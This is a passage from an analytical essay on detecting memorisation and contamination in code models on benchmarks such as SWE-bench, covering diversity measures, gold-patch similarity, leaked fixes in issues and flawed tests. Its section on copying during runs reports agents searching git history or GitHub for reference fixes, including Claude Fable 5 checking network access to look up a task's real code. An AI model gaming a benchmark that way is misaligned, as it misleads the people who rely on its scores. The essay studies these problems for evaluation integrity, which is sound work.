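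The choice of reward has a large effect. *Beyond pass@k* trained three models with several kinds of reinforcement learning, using the same training budget for each, and took 200 answers to every test problem. When the reward depended only on correctness, diversity as measured by JPlag fell relative to the base model in 57% of comparisons and rose in 36%. The average fall was small, at 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second reward also penalised answers that resembled one another. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the two rewards gave these results:

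| Reward | Solved on the first attempt | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 79.1% | 0.305 |
| Correct answers that differ from one another | 90.0% | 0.927 |

Both versions started from the same base model and had the same benchmark available for training, but one version's solutions were three times as diverse as the other's. If anything, a diversity test would have flagged the less accurate version as memorising the answers. The version that solved more problems also gave more varied solutions, so competence does not inevitably reduce diversity. Developers could train a model this way to hide recall from a diversity test, though the penalty in this experiment was meant to improve performance over several attempts.

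### Easy problems and scattered failures

Diversity also depends on how often a model gets the answer right. There are usually many more wrong answers than right ones, so a model that often fails may give varied answers simply because its mistakes vary.

How often a model solves a problem can greatly affect how often its answers match, even without recall. Suppose a model recalls nothing and that, for both an easy and a hard problem, two correct answers match 60% of the time and wrong answers never match anything. If the model solves the easy problem in 95% of runs, about 54% of all pairs of answers will match. If it solves the hard problem in 20% of runs, only about 2% will.

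Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across all answers and then across only the correct ones. On HumanEval, the loss of diversity from post-training was less than 10% as large when they counted only correct answers. Almost all the lost variety had been in wrong answers, which became rarer as the model improved. A fall in diversity on HumanEval may therefore mean only that a model has become better at programming.

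These are the diversity and solve rates that *Beyond pass@k* also reports for the easiest and hardest of its three benchmarks after training with the correctness-only reward. The Vendi score here uses embeddings.

| Model and benchmark | Solved on the first attempt | JPlag diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 72.4% | 0.301 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming contests | 16.8% | 0.396 | 2.32 |
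| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1% | 0.305 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming contests | 17.4% | 0.370 | 2.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B, MBPP | 64.8% | 0.555 | 1.81 |
| Olmo 3 7B, programming contests | 14.5% | 0.465 | 3.20 |

All three models gave more varied answers to the harder problems, as measured by the Vendi score. JPlag shows the same pattern for the two Qwen models but the opposite for Olmo. The pattern also reversed for Qwen3-4B when the reward penalised similar answers, with a JPlag diversity of 0.822 on MBPP and 0.523 on the contest problems. Models therefore often give similar answers to easy problems, but this depends on the measure and on the model's training. Contest solutions also tend to be longer, so length may explain some of the difference.

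Some easy problems, such as the Django username fix, have only a few sensible answers. Easy problems, like recall, make a model both more successful and more repetitive. If a study compares suspected leaks that the model solves with ordinary problems that it usually fails, the suspected leaks will probably show lower diversity even if the model recalls none of them.

### Controlling for the rival causes

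Defenders of diversity tests can answer several of these objections by changing how they collect and compare the answers.

When answers are sampled above temperature 0, as in CDD, they vary mainly because of the model's uncertainty rather than rounding errors. For code, this need not reduce accuracy much. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers varied least at temperature 0 and most at temperature 1, but passed a similar share of tests at 0, 0.5 and 1.

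However, a higher temperature does not undo the effects of training. When *Beyond pass@k* raised the temperature from 1 to 2 for Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone, JPlag diversity on MBPP rose only from 0.297 to 0.417. The version trained to avoid similar answers reached 0.822 at temperature 1. A model's diversity on other problems is therefore a better baseline for judging its diversity on a suspect problem than a threshold borrowed from another model.

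Length is easier to correct for. If a share A of outputs of length L match exactly, the average agreement per token is:

q = A^(1/L)

Suppose a 20-token answer matches in 90% of comparisons and a 200-token answer matches in 50%. The per-token match rate, q, is about 0.9947 for the short answer and 0.9965 for the long one, so the long answer is the stronger sign of recall even though it matches less often. This correction for length is rough, because a long answer full of standard code will have a high q whether or not it was in the training data. It also cannot be used when no outputs match exactly, although a researcher could then compare only the first 50 or 100 tokens.

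Matching problems by difficulty is harder, because recall changes the most obvious measure of difficulty, the model's own solve rate. A difficult problem whose solution the model has memorised will look easy. If researchers pair it with a truly easy problem, both may have low diversity, and the researchers will miss the recall they were trying to find. An estimate that doesn't depend on the model would be safer, such as the SWE-bench Verified annotators' judgements of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Even these are imperfect, because a fix that takes a person an hour may be routine for a model.

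Comparing only correct answers removes the effect of scattered failures without matching problems by difficulty. But it needs several correct answers per problem, so it can't be used on a problem that the model solves once in 50 attempts. It also misses cases where a model keeps recalling a solution that fails the tests.

The remaining option is to measure structure instead of text. In an example from *Beyond pass@k*, two programs find the largest number in a mixed list by the same steps but with different variable names. JPlag rates their similarity at 1.00, while comparing individual tokens gives 0.45. A rounding error that only changed a variable name would therefore not affect a structural measure either.

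But structural measures can also make independently derived solutions look more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made answers much less varied in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more so. If the same is true of code, a model that solves a problem afresh may give answers that differ in names and layout but share one structure. Those answers would count as repeats under a structural measure, though a text measure would rate them as diverse.

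## How often do models reproduce the gold patch, and what else explains a match?

Low code diversity shows that a model has settled on an answer, but not where the answer came from. Similarity to the gold patch might show the source, if a model working from the issue and the repository would seldom write the same code as the human programmers. In ordinary runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the model is given the issue and the repository, about one submitted patch in fifteen contains the exact gold patch. Recall could explain these matches, but so could small fixes, helpful bug reports, strict tests, training methods and copying.

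### Four measures of likeness

The strictest measure is exact match, which requires every block of lines that the gold patch changes to appear unaltered in the model's patch. The other measures give partial credit.

Added-line overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, compares the lines that the two patches add:

overlap = distinct lines that both patches add ÷ distinct lines that either patch adds

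The sequence-matcher ratio works on characters. Python's `difflib` library finds the longest run that two texts share, then searches the text on either side of it for more:

ratio = 2 × characters in the shared runs ÷ characters in both texts together

Finally, 12-token containment takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and gives the share that also occur in the reference.

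These measures can disagree sharply on a small fix. In the username problem, the gold patch changes the faulty line to `regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'`. Comparing other versions of the line with this one gives:

| Line | Exact match | Added-line overlap | Sequence-matcher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse's suggestion, with `\A` in place of `^` | No | 0 | 0.94 |
| The original bug, with `$` in place of `\Z` | No | 0 | 0.93 |

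The sequence-matcher ratio gives almost the same score to a working repair and to the bug itself, so a high ratio means little when the fix changes only a few characters.

Containment is no use for a fix this small, because Python splits the whole line into three tokens, too few to form a 12-token run. It suits long programs better, but renaming can hide copying. Each changed token breaks up to 12 runs, so a copy with one changed token in every 20 keeps only 40% of its runs. Containment divides by the length of the generated code, not the reference, so a short program copied entirely from a long one scores 100%.

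### Exact matches among SWE-bench submissions

In November 2025, one of SWE-bench's maintainers published an exact-match check of submissions to the benchmark's leaderboards. The script removed comments, ignored files that the gold patch does not edit, and then looked for each block of the gold patch in the submitted patch, so a model could make extra changes elsewhere and still match.

| Benchmark | Average exact-match rate | Range across submissions |
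|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) | 6.7%, or about 34 problems | 0% to 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 problems) | 4%, or 12 problems | 0% to 11.2% |
| Full SWE-bench (2,294 problems) | 2.45%, or about 56 problems | 0% to 4.05% |

The average for Verified leaves out a submission called Honeycomb, which seemed to match 78.7% of the gold patches there and 87.2% on Lite. A verbatim gold patch should pass the tests, yet Honeycomb's match rate was far higher than its success rate. The rates differed because its file for Verified contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and most of the extra ones were probably gold patches included by accident. Only 16 of the 500 patches that counted (3.2%) matched.

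The maintainers now plan to ask for an explanation when a submission matches more than 20% of the gold patches. This should catch anyone who submits the gold patches, but it is a poor test for recall. A model that recalled 50 fixes and matched the rest at the average rate would match only about 16% of the gold patches.

The average of 34 matches does not require recall either. Annotators estimated that about 195 of the problems in Verified would take under 15 minutes to fix. If all the matches were on those problems, models would be matching roughly one in six of them, which seems easy to do without having seen the answers. The survey does not break the matches down by the size of the fix, so a few could be long ones, which would be much harder to explain without recall.

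Removing comments helps find identical code, but it discards some of the best evidence of recall, because two programmers who write the same code rarely describe it in the same words.

### Partial matches in larger tasks

Larger tasks leave more room for independent solutions to differ. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, on refactoring and on writing tests. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. They compared each successful patch with the reference solution and report these averages for agents running in their developers' own software:

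| Task | Model | Added-line overlap | Sequence-matcher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Raghavendra and colleagues expected that a model recalling the solutions would produce a cluster of patches with similarity near 1. They conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but add that this does not rule out contamination or memorisation.

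The averages are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because they can hide a cluster of near-perfect matches, which would indicate recall. If 30% of the refactoring patches were perfect copies and the other 70% had an overlap of 0.30, the average would still be 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues also take the refactoring figures to mean that agents shared a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch. The true share is probably higher, because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across both patches. Two patches that each add 100 lines and share 68 score only 0.52.

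High overlap in refactoring is not strong evidence of recall, though. Many of the lines a refactoring patch adds are moved from elsewhere in the code, so any correct solution will contain them. The tasks also specify the new code's interface in 64% of cases. Someone writing tests can choose the names, structure and cases to check, and the overlap there was only about 0.1.

Much clearer signs of memorisation appear when models write entire projects. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, gave 13 models written specifications for 186 software projects, each based on a public GitHub repository. The median repository had about 7,400 lines of code. The agents started in an empty workspace without internet access, so they had no obvious way to copy the original. Ding and colleagues measured 12-token containment on one attempt per task and averaged the pass rate over four. The results for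 eight of the models were:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 51.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 61.2% |
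| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 45.2% |

The five models not in the table also had no task above 50% containment. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks without ever exceeding 14.4% containment, so the specifications left more than one sensible way to write these projects. The Claude models' overlap is therefore very hard to explain except by memorisation. The GPT models' low containment does not rule out memorisation, because a model that renamed variables throughout a remembered program could still score low.

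Reproducing much of the reference code did not guarantee success. Claude Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with more than 50% containment than on the rest, and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, but Claude Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. Opus 5 had 25 such tasks, so its difference amounts to two or three successes. Dropping those tasks would lower its overall pass rate by only about 1.3 points.

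One reason may be that a project passes only if it passes every hidden test. A model could recall most of a project's code and fail because of one missing feature. Models generally wrote far fewer lines than the original programmers, and containment does not penalise them for leaving out parts of the reference. The small differences do not establish that recall was useless, because the tasks with high overlap may have been harder than the others. In that case, the models might have done much worse on them without recall.

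### How Anthropic screens its own scores

Developers can compare a new model's patches with the gold patches before publishing a score. Anthropic reported doing this in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that document, a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability of memorisation on a scale from 0 to 1. The Claude model looked for verbatim code and distinctive matching comments, and discounted any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule-based check looked for copied comments, according to a companion page, *swe bench*. Anthropic removed a problem from every model's score if either Mythos Preview or an older comparison model had a flagged patch for it.

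At the main threshold of 0.7, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each benchmark. Anthropic chose this setting to catch as much memorisation as possible, at the price of more false alarms. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting the full 3.5 points from each original lead gives the smallest lead that could remain:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Original lead | Smallest lead after screening |
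|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. The result held at other thresholds, and the model also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. This is good evidence that recognisable copying of the gold patch accounts for only a small part of the lead. However, the screen cannot remove memorised solutions that look different from the gold patch. The scores in the first two columns are from before screening.

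As Anthropic relaxed the filter and returned flagged problems to the benchmark, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. The pattern counts against the idea that every flagged fix was obvious, because the older models would then have solved those problems too. But part of the pattern would arise without memorisation, because a patch that closely matches the gold patch nearly always passes, so the filter mostly flags problems that Mythos Preview solved.

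Later models have scored slightly higher. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports 95% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. It refers readers to the Mythos Preview document for memorisation screening.

### Small fixes with few sensible answers

The most obvious explanation for a match, other than memorisation, is convergence, where the model arrives at the same fix independently. Convergence is less likely when the fix involves more arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable or which condition to check first. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of making each choice the way the original programmer did, independently of the others. It will match a fix with three choices 34% of the time, a fix with ten choices about 3% of the time, and a fix with 30 choices about twice in 100,000 attempts. Real choices are not independent, because a model that follows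 a project's style will match many of them together, so the actual probabilities fall more slowly as the number of choices grows.

Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified are short. Besides the quick fixes, Brand and Denain report that another 52% of the problems would take between 15 minutes and an hour, with fixes that change 14 lines on average. Only 8% would take one to four hours, and their fixes average 50 lines. A verbatim match on one of these 50-line fixes would be far more suspicious than a match on a quick fix.

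Estimating how often convergence happens requires models that have not trained on the code in question. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared models given extra training on a set of functions with models that were not. Models without the extra training still wrote functionally similar code in up to 6.3% of cases, with the highest rate from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model writing C. Some of these cases may reflect earlier exposure instead of convergence. Models with the extra training wrote such code substantially more often, so similarity is evidence of exposure when there is a baseline for comparison. Comparing human programmers' fixes with one another would provide a different baseline.

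The same study found that 66.9% of the functions flagged for textual similarity did not do the same thing as the original. They shared boilerplate, documentation or fragments of code with it, but not its underlying logic. A match should therefore count as stronger evidence of memorisation when it includes that logic.

### Bug reports that contain the fix

A model can also match the gold patch because the issue text tells it what to write. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that passed all the tests in the full SWE-bench. An agent based on GPT-4 had written them. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the gold patch and sorted them as follows:

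| Category | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.74% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.75% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.59% |

In one leaked case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the bug report contained the exact code needed for the fix. Solution leakage was equally common in SWE-bench Verified, where it affected 37 of the agent's 112 successful patches. The human screening that produced Verified removed vague issues and unfair tests, but those criteria don't exclude issues that contain their own fix.

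These figures probably overstate how often the agent was given the answer. Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions that appeared in the discussion below an issue, assuming that models receive those comments. In the standard set-up for Verified, models receive only the issue's title and description. The study also has no category for a patch that matches the gold patch without a leak. It therefore shows that leakage is common, but not what share of matches leakage causes.

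Brand and Denain object to calling this a leak. People who report bugs to open-source projects often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to, so a benchmark of real issues should include such suggestions. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't make gold similarity a better signal of memorisation, because a model can still match the gold patch by copying the suggested code.

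Comparing the suggested fix with the gold patch can sometimes help show whether a model used the issue text or recalled the patch. Projects often alter a suggested fix before adopting it, as Django did with Grosse's. If the model's patch follows the suggestion where it differs from the gold patch, the issue text is the likely source. If it follows several arbitrary changes that appear only in the gold patch, recall becomes more plausible. Two Django issues that contain their own fix affected a test, discussed later, that combined code diversity and gold-patch similarity.

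Aleithan and colleagues also built a new benchmark, SWE-bench+, from issues that contain no solution and date from after the models' training. The GPT-4 agent had solved 12.47% of the original benchmark, or 3.97% counting only correct patches without leaks, but it solved just 0.55% of the new issues. Although the 3.97% already excludes leaked solutions, the fall to 0.55% doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the new issues may have been harder.

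### Tests that accept only one solution

Studies such as *SWE Atlas* measure similarity to the gold patch only on patches that pass the tests. If the tests reject correct solutions that differ from the gold patch, the patches that pass will resemble it more than the model's answers normally do. Suppose a model writes 100 correct solutions to a problem, and 20 of them use the same function name as the gold patch. If the tests accept every correct solution, 20% of the passing solutions share the name, but if the tests call the function by that name, only those 20 pass and the share rises to 100%.

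OpenAI found many such tests when it audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified. These were problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for behaviour that the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
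| Other flaws | 5.1% |

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue asks that a diagram generator use type annotations, and the gold patch adds a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import it, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. A SymPy problem has tests that are too wide. The gold patch fixes three bugs and the tests check all three, but the issue describes only one.

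The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so its 59.4% does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. SWE-bench Pro also has this problem. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 789 attempts at it, in which the hidden tests rejected reasonable patches in 24% of cases.

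When tests are narrow, similarity to the gold patch among passing patches is weaker evidence of memorisation, because some of it comes from the tests. Passing is stronger evidence, though, because a model that hasn't learned the required name should usually fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve, including the one that required `edit_only`, a parameter that GPT-5.2 associated with a particular Django release. A model could also guess a name, and OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with `get_annotation` independently, but success on many such problems would be harder to attribute to luck.

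### Training that rewards likeness to human patches

Some developers train models to write patches like those of human programmers, which can raise gold similarity on problems that the model has never seen. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used reinforcement learning on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model an issue and the relevant code, collected 16 attempted fixes, and scored each one as follows:

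- If the patch had the wrong format, the reward was −1.
- Otherwise, the reward was the sequence-matcher ratio between the patch and the one that the project adopted, from 0 to 1.

This avoids running tests, which takes a lot of resources for many real projects. The trained model solved 41% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result at the time for a model of its size.

Wei and colleagues excluded all SWE-bench repositories from this training, so the model did not learn those gold patches from it. But the reward favours any habit that makes patches resemble human ones, such as changing as few lines as possible or keeping to the style of the surrounding code. A model with these habits should score higher on gold similarity than one that learned only from test results, even if both had the same exposure to the benchmark.

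*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) continued the practice, training models with two versions of the reward, one based on textual similarity to the gold patch and one on another model's judgement of whether the two patches meant the same thing. The reward based on the model's judgement gave better results. Textual similarity below 0.5 tended to be an unreliable guide for training, which fits the idea that a correct fix can look very different from the human one.

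Rewarding a model for writing patches similar to human ones explains a moderately high sequence-matcher ratio better than it explains a verbatim match. While Wei and colleagues were training their model to imitate human patches, exact matches stayed near zero. Learning the general style of human fixes evidently does not teach a model every detail of a particular fix.

### Copying the answer during the run

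An agent that can run commands may find the gold patch instead of remembering it. A project's repository normally includes its history of changes, recorded by a program called git. If the benchmark's copy includes changes made after the bug report, the agent can search the history for the fix. It may also be able to download the current version of the project. The resulting patch can match the gold patch perfectly in every run, even though the model neither recalled the fix nor worked it out.

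ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports on a finding by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve warned that a leaderboard may not reflect real coding ability if agents can access the original solution.

A model that recognises a task can end up copying the existing solution. Snorkel's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes an attempt by Claude Fable 5 at a task from Immich, a photo-management program. The model wrote that the task appeared to match a real change in the project and that it would check whether it had network access to look at the actual code. Snorkel had deliberately allowed internet access because setting up software is part of the test. Fewer than 1% of attempts in its first results showed signs of cheating, but Snorkel tightened the rules after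 seeing how Fable 5 behaved.

Unlike recall, copying usually leaves a record, because the run's log lists the agent's commands. Raghavendra and colleagues removed the original git history from their tasks but had to allow internet access. They found in the logs that two models had tried to fetch content from GitHub in 4 of 210 attempts. All four failed the task, so copying cannot explain the similarity among the successful patches. A study cannot attribute a match to the model's memory unless it checks the logs or blocks access to both the git history and the internet.

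### Is gold similarity worth measuring?

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, considered detecting memorisation by measuring how closely models' output matched human-written code, but decided against it. They had trained classifiers to distinguish human-written Python from code that four language models wrote for the same descriptions. On code from newer repositories, which none of the models could have trained on, the classifiers' AUC fell by an average of 26.3 percentage points. One possible reason was that the models had memorised some of the older code.

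Rahman and colleagues rejected the idea because many of the functions have only a few natural implementations. A function that returns a stored value or sorts a list in the usual way will look much the same whoever writes it. Comparing different kinds of code would not help either. If short functions matched more often than whole classes, the models might have memorised more functions, or functions might be easier to write identically. The researchers could not tell which without knowing what the models had trained on.

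This was the right decision for their data, which consisted of standalone functions and classes, often short. They wanted to explain an average similarity across thousands of these, and obvious code can easily outweigh distinctive code in such an average. The argument is much weaker for a single long match, because each additional arbitrary choice makes convergence less likely. In *E2E-SWE*, some models reproduced almost entire programs that others wrote quite differently.

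Matching comments are particularly useful evidence of memorisation. No test requires a comment to use the original wording, so when a model reproduces a distinctive comment found only in the gold patch, the match is hard to explain without recall or copying. Reproducing an unusual internal variable name, an unnecessary step or a harmless mistake from the gold patch is similar evidence. These details count only if they were absent from the material the model received. A comment that appears elsewhere in the repository, or a name that follows the project's usual pattern, is not evidence of memorisation.

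Gold similarity would therefore be more informative if it excluded whatever the issue, the existing code or the tests dictate. That would leave almost nothing to compare in the username fix. For a 50-line patch with its own helper functions and comments, an exact match would be strong evidence that the model had seen the original, and the log of the run could help determine whether the model reproduced it from memory or copied it.

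## What does a match show when the model is denied the information it needs?

A match with the gold patch is weak evidence of memorisation when the issue and the surrounding code would lead any competent programmer to the same fix. Researchers can prevent a model from working out the fix this way by leaving information out of the prompt. If the model still produces the right code, memorisation becomes a much more likely explanation.

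Leaving information out should reduce matches much more for a model that has to work out the fix than for one that has stored it. Suppose exposed models match a gold patch 60% of the time and unexposed models 40% when given the full issue and code. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a match multiplies the odds of exposure by 1.5. With most of the information gone, the rates might fall to 20% and 1%, and a match would multiply the odds by 20. A failure to match would be only weak evidence against exposure, because even exposed models would fail 80% of the time.

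The clearest results come from prompts that contain nothing about the target problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one test problem, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other problems from the same benchmark. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, counting only problems whose description and reference solution both matched in full. It even repeated the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% under the same conditions. A model cannot use programming skill to work out the exact wording of a problem it has not received, so these matches establish memorisation.

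Tests based on SWE-bench usually withhold less information. The prompt still contains the issue text, the project's name or part of the code, and a model may be able to guess the rest.

### Naming the file without seeing the project

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models received no code and no list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file the gold patch changes. About a quarter of the issues mention a relevant path, so the study also reports accuracy on the remaining issues.

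| Problems | Number | Accuracy, all issues | Accuracy, no path in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Others from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56% | 31–47% |
| RefactorBench (refactoring tasks) | 39 | 17–51% | 15–50% |
| C# projects | 75 | 20–36% | 6–25% |

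These ranges come from the study's charts, which differ from its text in two places. The text gives accuracy as no more than 53% on the other Python projects and 50% to 68% on the newer issues. The discrepancy does not affect the main finding. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on Verified, scored 76% there, 59% on the newer issues and 55% on the other projects.

Liang and colleagues take the drop in accuracy from Verified to newer issues as a sign that models have memorised particular problems, and the drop from SWE-bench to other projects as a sign that they have memorised the 12 SWE-bench projects unusually well. The second claim has little support. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 67% on Verified, 64% on the rest of SWE-bench, and 50% on both the newer issues from SWE-bench projects and the issues from other Python projects. If models had memorised the SWE-bench projects unusually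 well, they should have scored higher on the newer issues from those projects than on issues from elsewhere. The RefactorBench and C# results add little evidence, because RefactorBench instructions average only 15 tokens, against 451 for issues in Verified, and C# is a different language.

The gap between old and new issues is therefore what needs explaining. Memory of the old fixes would produce it, but so would changes in the projects. A newer issue may concern a file that the project added or moved after the model was trained, and newer bugs may be harder to locate.

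The newer issues are also an imperfect control. Most of them appeared after the collection of SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but some of the models date from 2025 and may have trained on them. If so, the 50% average partly reflects memorisation, and the gap understates the effect of exposure.

A model can also guess the right file from the issue. The username problem concerns `UsernameValidator`, and the faulty line is in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, where anyone who knows how Django arranges its files would look first.

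Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, measured how well a model can find a faulty file from such names. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the file from up to 100 candidates. One version saw each file's path and first 50 lines, and the other saw only the path. On 300 SWE-bench problems, the version that saw both ranked a correct file first in 57.0% of cases, and the path-only version did so in 55.7%. When the researchers replaced the paths with meaningless identifiers, these figures fell to 39.7% and 0.3%. Matching words in the issue to words in the paths was therefore enough to find a correct file more than half the time.

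Those models chose from a list, whereas the models in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* had to supply the file path. This requires knowledge of the project's layout or a guess at it, but a model can do it without having seen the fix.

### Newer issues and a list of files

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test with better controls. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files a fix would change, first with only the issue text and then with a list of the project's files as well. Besides SWE-Bench-Verified, they used 500 issues from five other Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, after discarding vague ones by hand. They also used 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025 from SWE-rebench, which continually adds new problems. The models should not have seen the fixes for these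 later issues, because their training cutoff, according to the paper, was November 2024.

The results for Claude 3.5 were as follows, and those for Claude 3.7 were similar:

| Problems | Issue only: found all files | Issue only: found at least one | With file list: found all files | With file list: found at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
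| SWE-rebench, January | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where Claude 3.5 did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. But finding every file is harder when a fix changes several. A model with a 43% chance of finding each file, independently of the others, would find all the files in a three-file fix 8% of the time. When Claude 3.5 found at least one file from the issue alone, it found every file 89% of the time on Verified and 28% on BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox fixes usually change more files.

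Counting answers with at least one correct file has the opposite bias, because a fix that changes several files gives the model more chances to get one right. Verified still leads on this measure when the model sees only the issue, at 73% against 43% or less, so the number of files cannot explain the whole gap.

Without the file list, Claude 3.5's rate of finding at least one file was 52 percentage points lower on the January issues but only 11 points lower on Verified. The model could evidently produce many of the Verified projects' file paths without the list. This is good evidence of memory, but a model could learn those paths from any copy of Django's code without seeing the fixes. The other projects may also be less widely copied than Django.

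A model can reason its way to the right files when it is given a file list, although Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that it cannot in either setting. Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 87% of the January issues, which it could not have memorised if the stated training cutoff is right.

### Rewriting a deleted function

A model can know where a project keeps its validators without knowing the code of a particular fix. In their second test, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the gold patch modifies and asked models to write them again. The prompt contained the issue, the rest of the file and the name of each missing function, but not its parameters or documentation. The score was the share of 5-token runs in the model's code that also appear in the gold version.

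| Model | Verified | Full SWE-bench | Newer issues, same projects | Other Python projects | C# projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 34.9% | 28.7% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.6% | 26.2% | 16.5% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

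Opus 4's overlap with the gold code was almost twice as high on Verified as on newer issues from the same projects. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini showed much weaker signs of memorisation, and both had their highest overlap on C#. They still named the right file for 63% and 68% of Verified problems, so a model can be good at naming files without reproducing much of the code in them.

Most fixes change only a few lines of a function. A model that remembers the old, buggy version could therefore have a high overlap with the gold version too. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues calculated:

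difference = overlap with the fixed function − overlap with the buggy function

For Opus 4, the difference was +6.2 percentage points on Verified, +4.0 on the full SWE-bench and −2.0 on the newer issues. Subtracting these from the overlap scores implies that its code overlapped with the buggy functions by about 28.7% on Verified and 20.2% on the newer issues. Its overlap was therefore 8.5 points higher on Verified even for code from before the fix, about half the 16.7-point gap for the fixed code. General familiarity with the older code could account for the 8.5-point gap.

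A positive difference doesn't prove memorisation either, because a model that understands the issue's description of the bug should also write something closer to the fixed version. The reversal on newer issues is more informative, because Opus 4 had a description of the bug there too. It may have memorised the fixed versions of older functions but only the buggy versions of newer ones, or the newer bugs may have been harder and Opus 4 failed to fix them more often.

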